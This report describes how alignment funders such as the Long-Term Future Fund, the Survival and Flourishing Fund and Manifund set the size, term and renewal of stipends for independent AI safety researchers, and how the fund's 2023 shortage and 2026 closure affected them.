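# How alignment funders paid independent researchers, and what the grants could sustain

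## What an individual grant consists of, and who gives them

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. In experimental work, researchers examine the insides of trained neural networks, or train small ones, to find out what they learn and why. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as trying to define what it means for a machine to have a goal. Many alignment researchers work for an AI company, a university or a non-profit laboratory. Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants, savings or donations.

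People become independent researchers for different reasons. Some cannot find a job, because AI companies' safety teams hire few people each year and, according to people looking for work in the early 2020s, courses and fellowships produced more newcomers than the field had posts for. Others could find a job but do not want it, because they think the company's products are dangerous or because no employer is interested in their question. A doctorate offers years of pay, but only to students whose supervisors accept the topic. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds linked to the effective altruism movement, pointed out in 2026 that applicants who cannot get a grant in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job. Some funders like having researchers work outside established organisations. Manifund, a charity that passes donors' money to people and projects through its website, argued in 2025 that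 its grants help start new independent organisations, when talent would otherwise concentrate in AI companies and large charities.

An independent researcher may pursue a single project, which ends in a paper or a piece of software after a few months, or a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions and methods that takes years to work through. An agenda usually has one lead researcher, who started it or does most of the work. Grants to individuals run for months, so how a researcher carries on an agenda with them depends on the details of the award.

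### Size, term, timing and renewal

The features of a grant that matter most for planning are its size, its term (the number of months it pays for), the wait between application and decision, and renewal. A renewal is a further grant to the same person for the same line of work, usually after a new application.

A hypothetical grant might pay a researcher $60,000 for six months, with a decision two months after the application and a new application needed to continue. This is a stipend, which covers a person's salary or living costs for a stated period. It comes to $10,000 a month, but the researcher does not take all of that home. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which invited individuals to apply to a new funding programme, Habryka (2023) told those who would live on the money to ask for the full payroll cost, including self-employment tax. The stipend can also be compared with counterfactual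 pay, which is what the grantee would probably earn in the job they would otherwise take. For someone who can train large neural networks, that may be several times the stipend.

To renew a grant without a gap in pay, a researcher must apply before it ends, early enough to allow for the wait for a decision. If that wait is two months, a researcher on a six-month, $60,000 grant must reapply by the end of the fourth month, with four months of results to show. If she waits until the grant ends, she can present all six months of work but then goes two months without income, which spreads the $60,000 over eight months at $7,500 each. A one-year grant with the same wait leaves ten months of results to show. A six-month grant with a six-month wait leaves none, since she would have to reapply on the day the first grant began.

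The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants from the fortune of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, says a full round in 2026 takes six to eight months. To reduce the wait, it also offers speculation grants, which one person can award quickly from a personal budget. Most recipients have that money within a month of approval. Habryka described donors playing "donor-chicken", each holding back to see whether another would pay first. Habryka also wrote that weeks or months of uncertainty on every application slow down small experiments, because an applicant can need months to get from an idea to starting on it, or from a successful trial to the next step.

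Under the hypothetical terms, three years of work would take an initial award and five renewals. If each renewal had an 80% chance of approval, also a hypothetical figure, the chance of getting all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With one-year terms, three years would take only two renewals, and the chance would rise to 64%. This calculation understates the odds for a strong researcher, whose chances should improve as their record grows and who can try another funder after a refusal. It also treats renewals as independent, although a bad year for donations can hurt every applicant at once.

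Real awards give an idea of how typical $60,000 for six months is. From March 2022 to March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which was run by EA Funds and for years paid many independent researchers, received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, about 30%. The grants came to roughly $9.1 million and averaged $34,600. That average mixes salaries with travel money and short visits, so it is a poor guide to anyone's pay. More useful are the sample awards that two of the fund's staff, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, composed in 2023 by altering and blending real applications, to give donors a picture of what their money would buy. They included:

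| Sample award | Sum | Term | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning PhD developing a new approach to interpretability (explaining what happens inside a neural network) | $120,000 | 12 months | $10,000 |
| Recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher on safety evaluations | $75,000 | 9 months | $8,333 |
| Computer science PhD in a cheap place to live, looking for new ways in which models fail | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,583 |
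| Physics PhD student moving into AI safety | $7,500 | 4 months | $1,875 |

The monthly figures are each grant's total divided by its length in months. The invented researcher is at the top of this range, and the fund had a published rule for setting such amounts. More notably, none of the sampled research stipends lasts longer than a year.

Renewal depends on the funder's circumstances as well as on the grantee's results. A funder has a funding bar, the score or quality that an application must reach at a given time, and the bar moves with the money available and the competition. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar twice between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, so equally good work could be funded before a change and rejected after it. One of the sample awards paid a junior software engineer $40,000 to continue alignment research for six months, and Zhang and Parikh put it in the tier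 that the fund would reach only with a lower bar than it had ever used. This is a single fictional case about a junior person, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that starting alignment research did not guarantee the funding to continue.

A commenter on Manifund's 2023 launch announcement, who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that much of the value in grantmaking comes from funding relationships of three to ten years or more. A series of six-month grants can add up to such a relationship, but neither side has promised it, so the researcher cannot plan around it.

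### Paying a person, a project or an organisation

Unlike a stipend, which pays for a person's time, a project grant pays for a result, and the need for money can end once the result exists. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a $190,000 grant made in January 2024 to a PhD student and an undergraduate, who paid consultants to write about 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge in weapons and cybersecurity. The questions became a standard test for methods that try to remove such knowledge from AI models, and other researchers could use the test even if its makers never received another grant.

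An organisation's budget pays for things that a researcher on a stipend has to find elsewhere or do without. Colleagues read drafts, find errors and share the dull parts of the programming. A manager notices when someone has been stuck for two months, and somebody other than the researcher writes the grant applications. Grant decisions come late, and an organisation with half a year's costs in the bank can postpone a hire while it waits, but a person on a stipend still has rent due. Most importantly, if an organisation's lead researcher leaves, someone else may already know the code, the half-finished proofs and why earlier attempts failed, whereas most of that knowledge is lost when a researcher on a personal stipend leaves.

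An organisation's budget is still not better in every case, partly because it costs far more. The earlier grants that Habryka listed as models in 2023 included $524,000 in general funding for the Fund for Alignment Research and $82,000 for a year's salary for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. An organisation can also drop a line of research that no longer attracts donors while keeping its staff. Work that has no agreed methods yet may suit a person working alone better than a team with a plan to deliver.

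Grants to individuals sometimes lead to new organisations. In October 2023 one of Manifund's grantmakers gave Robert Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, $7,200 so that he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. This is evidence that a very small stipend can lead to something lasting, but Manifund picked the case for a list of its best results in an appeal for donations, so it doesn't indicate how often that happens.

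In its 2026 account of the field, EA Funds says that organisations that can hire people and run projects are scarce, while fellowships, courses and training grants for individuals are plentiful by comparison. EA Funds was raising money to start organisations at the time, which is a reason for some caution. But its account fits the complaint of the newcomers who finished their training and could not find an employer.

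The law also makes it easier for a charity to fund another charity than a private person, because the funder must be able to show that a grant to a person serves a charitable purpose. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a person or project without charitable status. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the head of the Long-Term Future Fund lists grants to individuals among the kinds that took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund.

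### The five funders

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and specialised in early-stage work, much of it by individuals. By 2023 about 40% of its money had come from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder. It made more than 820 grants, totalling just under $35 million. In 2026 its managers stepped down to do other work and closed it, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that it no longer accepts applications or donations. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new full-time team. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, and individuals can apply.

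The Survival and Flourishing Fund dates from 2019. According to *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2019), it was then taking over much of the grantmaking of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to human survival. It typically funds organisations. In 2019 it could not pay individuals directly, and in 2026, with $20–40 million of Tallinn's money to distribute, it still requires independent researchers to have a fiscal sponsor before applying. EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* records that a sister body, Survival and Flourishing Projects, made smaller grants to individuals.

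Lightspeed Grants opened in 2023 with a budget of $5 million, mostly from Tallinn, and took applications from individuals as well as organisations. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, administered it and promised answers within 60 days, or 14 for urgent cases. There was no second round. Its closest successor is the platform that Habryka (2026) announced in *Lightcone Commons*. The platform accepts individuals, provides fiscal sponsorship where their work qualifies as charitable, and plans a round every three months, with the first recommendations due around 22 October 2026. All three programmes use versions of the S-process, a method of combining several evaluators' valuations into grant amounts.

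Manifund started its regranting programme in 2023. Donors give each regrantor a budget, and the regrantor decides which grants to make. The first 14 regrantors had between $50,000 and $400,000 each, mostly from an anonymous donor's $1.5 million. They looked for people and small organisations that needed $1,000 to $200,000. The programme has run every year since. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund has been raising money for 2026.

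Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In a press release on 18 November 2025, it took the name Coefficient Giving and put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of that goes to organisations. It funds individuals mainly through a programme for people who are training for, or moving into, work on global catastrophic risks. The programme's grants for 2022 to 2024 totalled $6,725,013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. The programme remains open, and Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* says it covers graduate study, unpaid internships and independent study, among other things.

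The five funders gave applicants fewer than five independent chances, because they shared money and some decision-makers. Tallinn funded two of them, and Moskovitz and Tuna funded a third, which supplied a large part of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that the fund also applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million that year. Habryka had worked on grants for both funds before he launched Lightspeed. However, he chose evaluators for Lightspeed who had no part in the adjacent Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, so an applicant whom one group rejected got a fresh reading from the other.

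To judge whether the size, term, timing and renewal of these awards affected which agendas lasted, one has to know, for each agenda, who was paying when the lead researcher left and whether anyone else could do the work by then. Knowing that an agenda stopped when a grant ran out is not enough, because lead researchers also leave when a company offers several times the pay or when the results disappoint them, and other people can continue an agenda after the person who started it has gone.

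## The Long-Term Future Fund: how stipends were set and renewed

The Long-Term Future Fund left an unusually full record of how it funded independent researchers. It published most of its grants with their amounts, and often their terms. Its managers also explained publicly how they scored applications and set stipends, and when they would renew a grant.

### From application to decision

Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time of year. The fund assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, possible harms and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above its funding bar, which was 2.0 for much of 2022 and 2.9 by the summer of 2023.

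One enthusiastic fund manager could carry an application that left the others lukewarm, and the managers wanted it that way. If the principal investigator gave an application 4 and two colleagues each gave it 2, the average of 2.67 would clear a bar of 2.5 but miss one of 2.9. Three scores of 2.4 would miss both. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that a grant with a chance of an exceptional result is more likely to have one excited supporter than a consensus behind it. They describe a $99,330 grant to a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, and it passed a vote even though two managers who had studied it closely doubted that it met the bar.

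The scores were precise only near the funding threshold, because managers used them to decide whether to fund a grant and took less care when the answer was obvious. The scores were therefore little help in deciding which of the fund's strongest grantees should get two years of pay instead of six months.

Joseph Bloom's application in early 2023 is an example of what a principal investigator considered. Bloom had been studying decision transformers, neural networks that learn to choose actions from records of past behaviour, and had identified some of the internal circuits that one used in a simple task. His principal investigator, Thomas Larsen, explained his reasons in *April 2023*, the fund's report on 16 months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Larsen thought the write-up was solid and the topic neglected, and a reference placed Bloom among the top three participants in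 a training course. Larsen also considered what Bloom would do without the money, which was probably to look for another funder and then for a job as a research engineer at a safety organisation. He encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs anyway, because he thought people generally get more done in an organisation, but he expected the competition to be too strong for Bloom to get one. The fund gave Bloom $50,000 for six months.

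The fund's managers made little use of formal calculation in these decisions. One guessed that they wrote out an explicit cost-effectiveness estimate for 5–20% of grants. Another usually compared an application with a grant he considered barely worth making.

The fund's statistics are easy to misread because they cover overlapping periods. The fund made 263 grants from March 2022 to March 2023, averaging $34,600. From January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, or about $37,200 each. Bergal and colleagues put the acceptance rate for the longer period at 37.4%, or 50% excluding applications that managers rejected at a first look. The 37.4% seems high compared with the 30% for the year to March 2023. The same report gives monthly averages of 69 applications in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, which would make nearly 1,200 over the 16 months, and 327 is about 28% of that.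 The published rate probably leaves out applications that were withdrawn or still awaiting a decision.

The next 11 months were harder for applicants. From May 2023 to March 2024 the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3% (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). It had paid out 141 grants, worth $5.36 million. All these figures include biosecurity, AI policy and other causes, so they do not show an alignment researcher's chances of acceptance.

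The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. At that speed, a researcher on a six-month stipend could reapply with almost five months of work to show and still hear back before the money ran out. But some applicants waited much longer, and a researcher planning a renewal had to allow for that. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 was still waiting about four months later, after two unanswered emails, and a manager apologised.

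### Setting the stipend

Applicants named the sum they wanted, and the fund's managers judged the request. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, described the usual steps in an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues, "How we set grant and stipend amounts". The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live, and took 70% of that. If the request was close to this figure, the fund paid the requested amount. If it was far off, the manager considered changing it based on the applicant's record, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount.

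Oliver Habryka, another of the managers, called the rule "industry stipend minus 30%". He described it as a compromise between paying so little that talented people would go into industry and paying so much that the fund would attract people who wanted an income without a boss and could get away with little visible progress.

Self-employment makes the real discount larger than 30%. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Take someone who could earn $200,000 in industry:

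- The stipend is 0.7 × $200,000 = $140,000.
- If self-employment costs 20% more, this is worth $140,000 ÷ 1.2, or about $117,000, as an employee's salary.
- If it costs 40% more, it is worth $140,000 ÷ 1.4 = $100,000.

The researcher therefore lives on the equivalent of 50–58% of the industry salary. Habryka may instead have meant that the 20–40% is added on top of the 70%, which would make the stipend $168,000 to $196,000 and remove most of the sacrifice. The lower figures are probably closer to what the fund did, because Parikh's steps include no such addition and he listed the lack of health insurance and office space among the drawbacks of taking a grant.

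The percentage also tended to fall as the outside salary rose. One guest manager said that the fund would probably not pay 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, but that 100% or more could be reasonable for someone whose alternative was $50,000. Parikh wrote that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Seventy per cent of $400,000 is $280,000, but the largest one-year stipend for an alignment researcher in either payout report was $220,000, for Alexander Turner. The researchers with the best outside offers therefore gave up the largest share of what they could have earned elsewhere, and were also the ones companies were most likely to recruit.

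Because the fund started from the amount requested, applicants who asked for less cost it less. In a later round, Robert Miles asked for a $71,000 stipend and received it. Zhang and colleagues considered this well below what he could earn elsewhere. They thought the low stipend made the grant cheap for its results, and counted that in its favour.

Some readers asked why the fund didn't use academic pay as its benchmark, since many grantees did academic-style research. One reply was that professors accept lower pay partly because they get prestige and tenure, which grants don't offer. Habryka was unsure about the level of the stipends. He had wondered since the late 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors, whether to cut them substantially and accept the loss of some talented people so that the fund could better survive the next shock. The fund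 seems to have kept stipends near their old level. In late 2024 it told donors that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years of work at about $100,000 each.

### Terms and amounts in the grant lists

The two payout reports name most recipients and describe each grant in a line or two. The table below covers every grant from September and October of 2022 and 2023 that went to one named person, paid for technical alignment research or training to do it, and had a stated duration. It excludes tuition and the organising of groups and courses. The table has 13 grants from 2022 and nine from 2023.

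| Term | September–October 2022 | September–October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 months | None | Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski $27,892; Shashwat Goel $12,000; Codruta Lugoj $7,537 |
| 6 months | Anshuman Radhakrishnan $55,000; Nicky Pochinkov $50,000; Jeremy Gillen $40,000; Logan Smith $40,000; Hoagy Cunningham $20,000 | Zachary Furman $40,000; Logan Smith $40,000; Matthias Dellago $25,907; Aidan Ewart $7,929 (part-time) |
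| 9 months | Magdalena Wache $62,040 (part-time) | None |
| 12 months | John Wentworth $180,000; David Udell $100,000; Garrett Baker $96,000; Brian Porter $60,000; Dan Valentine $25,000; Gunnar Zarncke $16,600 | Nicky Pochinkov $71,695; Ross Nordby $40,000 (part-time) |
| 24 months | John Burden $209,501 | None |

In the autumn of 2022, seven of the 13 grants lasted a year or more. In the autumn of 2023, only two of the nine did, and one of those was part-time. The sample is small and the fund was especially short of money in the second period, so this comparison may overstate how much grant terms shrank. The fund had no fixed term for its grants. In the same month, it gave Burden two years of pay and Cunningham six months.

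The pay varies even more than the terms, from about $1,300 a month for Ewart's part-time work to $15,000 for Wentworth. Differences in local salaries, experience and the size of the request could explain much of this range. Some grants may also have supplemented other income.

Many of the shortest grants were timed to fit a training programme. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors for a few months, had an extension phase for scholars who wanted to finish their projects, and the fund paid for much of it. In March and April 2024, the fund made seven grants to named people for MATS extensions or continued MATS projects, worth $15,075 to $62,150 each. Six lasted three or four months and one lasted six months. According to the fund, by late 2024 more than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical MATS cohort were applying to it for grants. It was also making more grants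 to people with some training and fewer to people at the very start of their careers, because courses and fellowships now served that second group.

The extensions were in effect project grants, and scholars could show the finished work to employers. Anyone who wanted to pursue a research agenda needed further grants.

### Renewal

Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, explained its renewal policy around the end of 2020. The fund was happy to renew a grant as long as the person was making strong progress and independent work still seemed the best option for them. He expected most grants not to be renewals, because many paid for a change of career or a one-off project. The bar for a renewal also tended to be higher than for a first grant.

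The bar was higher for renewals because the fund backed projects that would probably fail, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly. Before a first grant, nobody knows which projects will succeed, and a small chance of a large success is enough to justify the money. If the results are poor after six months, that chance has mostly gone. Gleave also saw first grants as a service to employers, who avoid risky hires because firing people is painful. A funded trial gives the researcher a portfolio and makes hiring them less risky.

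The Long-Term Future Fund was small when Gleave described this policy. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021, when Asya Bergal was its chair. Gleave named Miles and Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, as examples of renewals from the latest round. The fund had first paid Miles in April 2019 and Collman in November 2019.

The fund was still supporting Miles years later. In the period to March 2024 it gave him $121,575 for another year, which covered the $71,000 stipend and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. Zhang and colleagues noted that he had published hardly any videos in the previous year, though a long one had just appeared. They funded him because they thought his earlier videos had been unusually effective. So the fund could renew a grant after a year of little output if the earlier record was strong enough. But Miles's record consisted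 of popular videos, which are much easier to judge than half-finished theory.

How strictly the Long-Term Future Fund applied the higher bar depended on how much money it had. In one example the fund invented for donors in 2023, a computer scientist who had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety, and had little to show for it, wanted $85,000 to spend a year on a different topic. The managers said they might have funded this application at their bar of 2.0 but not at 2.5, so a disappointing first grant did not rule out a second at the lower bar. At the end of 2024, the fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* described disguised cases that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. The first was a researcher with several publications who wanted $60,000 to continue independent safety research for six months.

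For comparison with the policy, the table shows grants to the seven people who worked on alignment and had a grant made to them alone, with a stated term, in both payout reports. Where someone had more than one such grant in a report, the table uses the latest from the earlier report and the first from the later one.

| Researcher | Earlier grant | Later grant | Months between awards |
|---|---|---|---|
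| Samuel Brown | July 2022: $47,074 for 6 months | May 2023: $82,298 for 12 months | 10 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | September 2022: $50,000 for 6 months | October 2023: $71,695 for 12 months | 13 |
| Logan Smith | September 2022: $40,000 for 6 months | October 2023: $40,000 for 6 months | 13 |
| John Wentworth | September 2022: $180,000 for 12 months | January 2024: $200,000 for 12 months | 16 |
| David Udell | October 2022: $100,000 for 12 months | December 2023: $80,000 for 12 months | 14 |
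| Garrett Baker | October 2022: $96,000 for 12 months | March 2024: $17,500 for 3 months | 17 |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | April 2023: $32,000 for 4 months | November 2023: $43,159 for 6 months, paid to a company | 7 |

In all seven cases the time between the two awards was longer than the earlier term, by two months for Udell and by seven for Pochinkov and Smith. Lucius Bushnaq's awards were closer together, with one for six months in January 2023 and one for four months that May. He is not in the table because each of his grants paid for two people. The longer intervals do not prove that anyone went without pay. A stipend may start some time after the decision, other funders may have filled the gap, and the lists leave out grants that recipients asked to keep private. In Smith's case, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the fund had paid him $40,000 every six months for two years, which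 would make four grants, but the lists contain three, dated January 2022, September 2022 and October 2023. Either one is missing or the payments were less regular than the managers remembered.

The monthly rate fell for five of the seven between their earlier and later grants, stayed the same for Smith, and rose for Wentworth. Pochinkov's rate fell from $8,333 to $5,975, although his term doubled. The fund had less money by then, so the cuts may have been unrelated to the quality of anyone's work. Still, a good record did not reliably bring a raise, which someone of similar ability at a company would normally expect. The table also includes only people who got another grant, so it leaves out anyone who was turned down or who took a job and never reapplied.

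If the fund refused a renewal, it could do little to help the researcher find other funding. It sometimes forwarded applications to other funders with the applicant's permission, but Gleave said it had no systematic way of doing so. He mentioned the idea of a "demo day", an event where start-ups pitch to investors, but doubted there were enough potential funders to make one worthwhile.

### A bridge to a job, or a career?

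The managers disagreed about whether anyone should stay independent for long. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone, and he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues were more worried about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities, and were more willing to pay people to stay outside them.

One reader of Gleave's explanation objected that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection said little about the applicant. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one of her reasons for funding independent work. Gleave largely accepted the point. He had seen very talented people fail to get into doctoral programmes that would have admitted them a few years earlier, and he was glad to pay people who were likely to be hired later. But he was hesitant to have a large share of the field working alone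 for years, and if organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow.

Gleave, then, saw grants as a bridge to employment while jobs were scarce, and the need for them would fall as jobs increased. A manager who distrusted the institutions had a reason to fund independent work however many jobs there were. Gleave said that he might change his mind if there were thriving communities of independent researchers that could replace some of an organisation's mentoring and structure. The reader replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations had started without mentors, and with less support than independent researchers now had. Their success shows that people who start out alone can succeed, but we can't infer from it how many others tried and gave up.

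Later managers often shared Gleave's doubts, and Larsen expressed them when he funded Bloom. When the managers considered paying for a master's degree for Gabriel Mukobi, who wanted to do technical work on AI governance, one advantage they saw was that students have more social support and better mental health safeguards than independent researchers.

By late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund also argued for independence on political grounds. AI companies were paying for much of the technical safety work, and the fund argued that people outside them would find it easier to say when a company was behaving irresponsibly. That is a reason to keep someone independent even if they would get more research done in a company. The fund calculated that $1 million a year, split roughly evenly between the two groups, would support five to ten people in training or changing careers and two to five established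 researchers. It admitted that this was nowhere near enough to counterbalance the companies.

The disagreement mattered to applicants because so much depended on the principal investigator. Under the published steps, an established independent researcher had no right to return to the manager who had approved the first grant, and the managers changed over time. In the summer of 2023 the fund had four permanent managers and five guests, and Bergal was about to step down as chair. A researcher asking for a third year of pay might have to persuade a new manager that independent work was a sensible way to spend that year.

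### The fund in 2025 and 2026

EA Funds joined the Centre for Effective Altruism in July 2025. Under the arrangement described in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, the fund managers kept recommending grants, and the Centre reviewed their recommendations before paying. Parikh, who by then led the Long-Term Future Fund, later wrote that he had gradually adjusted what he would consider to fit what the Centre could handle. He called this a reasonable trade for the Centre but did not want to make it himself.

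When the managers announced the closure in August 2026, they had about $3.7 million left. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and other projects like those the fund used to support. The managers will allocate most of that through the first round of Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, where several donors choose from the same pool of applications. The other $0.9 million will go to the Transformative AI Fund as starting capital. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* also reports that the managers will allocate the final balance in late 2026. The managers are still considering pending applications and have copied them to Lightcone Commons where the applicant allowed it.

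Parikh gave several reasons for leaving: many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017, he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable, and he doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep knowledge needed to spot neglected ideas. The old fund had therefore relied mostly on people who made grants alongside research or running organisations. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is instead headed full-time by Lowe Lundin, who used to run an AI grants programme at another foundation. EA Funds was hiring a second full-time grantmaker in August, and Parikh is an adviser.

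The new fund keeps the open application form and expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. Its stated purpose is to help individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects get started. That suits someone beginning a research agenda, but it is less clear what the fund offers someone in the fourth year of one, who has no new project and needs another year of pay. EA Funds declined to promise a response time before the team knew what it could deliver, and warned that responses would be slow in the first few months. The first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026, should give the actual waiting times.

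## The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 shortage and the case for shorter instalments

In the summer of 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund nearly ran out of money. Researchers who wanted to renew a grant that year had to meet a higher standard than they had the first time, and some applicants waited months without knowing why. The shortage also started an argument about whether the fund should support more people by paying each for less time.

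### From the FTX collapse to the hold

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and organisations that lost funding had to look for other donors. Linch Zhang (2023), in a fundraising appeal he wrote with Parikh, thought that this and a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies explained much of the fall in donations to the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergal estimated how much money the whole field had left and raised the bar for grants from 2.0 to 2.5. The fund estimated that the higher bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. Meanwhile, applications, which had averaged 35 a month in late 2021, kept growing.

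Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% to 45% of the fund's money in 2022, depending on which of the fund's figures is used. In the summer of 2023 it stopped making fixed grants to the fund and offered instead to add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million. Both sides wanted more distance. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while chairing the fund, and the fund's managers hoped that having another funder would make small projects feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Donors could also be surer that their gifts increased the fund's total, since Open Philanthropy might previously have given $1 less for each extra $1 from the public.

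However, the match made the fund's income more sensitive to small donors. Until donors had given enough to use up Open Philanthropy's offer, a $100,000 fall in donations cost the fund $300,000, compared with $100,000 under a fixed grant.

Open Philanthropy could not take over the individual grants either. According to the discussion in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), Open Philanthropy had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and no open application for that kind of research. One of its grantmakers, who took part in the discussion, guessed that about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

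On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve. It had spent about $1 million a month from March to May, so this would last one more month. The managers raised the bar again, to 2.9, and put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above the existing bar on hold. Zhang then worked out what the fund needed for the next six months:

- Grants at $1 million a month and $200,000 of running costs came to $6.2 million.
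- Parikh expected about $700,000 in donations, which the match would turn into $2.1 million. That left a gap of $4.1 million.
- Another $1.05 million from donors would use up the match and bring in $3.15 million in total. Donors would have to supply the last $950,000 alone.

Habryka, one of the fund's managers, was not sure that it needed the full amount. He thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen, partly because many MATS scholars were asking for money to continue research they had just begun. But he was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million.

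By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang said this would allow it to spend around $550,000 a month, a little over half the target. Donors used up the match by 21 December, but grantmaking still averaged about $490,000 a month from May 2023 to March 2024, down from $760,000 over the previous 16 months, based on figures in Zhang and colleagues' payout report. The fund accepted 23.7% of the applications that passed a first look, down from the 50% Bergal and colleagues had reported, though that earlier figure is probably too high.

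### Who fell below the bar

The invented applications that Zhang and Parikh published for donors give some idea of which applicants went unfunded. Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and calculated what it would cost to fund everything above each possible bar. He and Zhang then based the examples on applications picked at random from each of the resulting budget ranges. The table shows the budget implied by each of the Long-Term Future Fund's three bars.

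| Bar | Period | Six-month budget | Example from the weakest group it would fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Before November 2022 | $7.5 million | Computer scientist with an earlier grant moving into agent foundations, $85,000 for 12 months |
| 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | $5 million | Recent master's graduate working on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, $75,000 for 9 months |
| 2.9 | From July 2023 | Between $1 million and $5 million | Some of the 2.5 group, but the fund did not say which |

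The fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months while the bar was 2.0. Applications had since become more numerous and, in the managers' view, better, so funding every application that met the old bar would now have cost more. The fund would have needed a higher bar or more money even if donations had held steady.

The computer scientist in the top row is the applicant who had little to show for an earlier grant. The new topic, agent foundations, is theoretical work on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Results can take years, so a researcher may have little to show at the end of a first grant. Zhang also described a more common kind of applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research but whose plan does not impress the managers. He thought the median application of this kind would have fallen just above 2.0 and a bit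 below 2.5.

About three months later, the Long-Term Future Fund published a second list, with examples of applications it had very narrowly rejected. Each was fictional but based on one to three real cases. Two of the applicants had received grants from the fund before. One had spent a year on a language model that plays chess, building a training dataset and doing some initial analysis, and wanted $25,000 to continue. The other wanted $50,000 for nine months' work on lie detectors for language models. This applicant's earlier, smaller grant had been "fairly successful", but its results were not in the top 5% among the previous year's grantees.

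The lie-detector case shows how the shortage affected people who wanted to turn a project into a research agenda. The applicant had completed the work funded by the first grant, written two workshop papers and placed in the top three in a competition at a major conference, but narrowly missed getting funding for nine more months. The managers chose these cases to persuade donors that good work was going unfunded, so the average rejected renewal was probably weaker.

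A reader asked whether such applicants could get funded by accepting 80% of what they requested. A 20% cut makes a grant 25% more cost-effective if the person does the same work. Parikh replied that the fund made such counter-offers fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive.

### Why the fund had no savings

The Long-Term Future Fund spread its spending over months, so a large gift in August might pay for grants in September and October, but it generally did not try to save money from good years for bad ones. If donations were unusually high, it would lower its bar for funding and look for more applicants. If they were unusually low, it would raise the bar or refer people to other funders.

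The managers had several reasons for this. They did not consider themselves experts on when the field would need money most, and thought donors should decide that by choosing when to give. Donors could also invest unspent money more aggressively than the fund, and had complained about charitable funds that were slow to pay out.

These are good reasons for a fund that pays for one-off projects, but weaker ones for a fund that people rely on for a salary. Suppose a researcher won a one-year grant in the summer of 2022 with a score of 2.6. If she reapplied a year later and an equally good proposal got the same score, it would fall below the new bar of 2.9. She could not foresee the refusal unless she followed the fund's finances.

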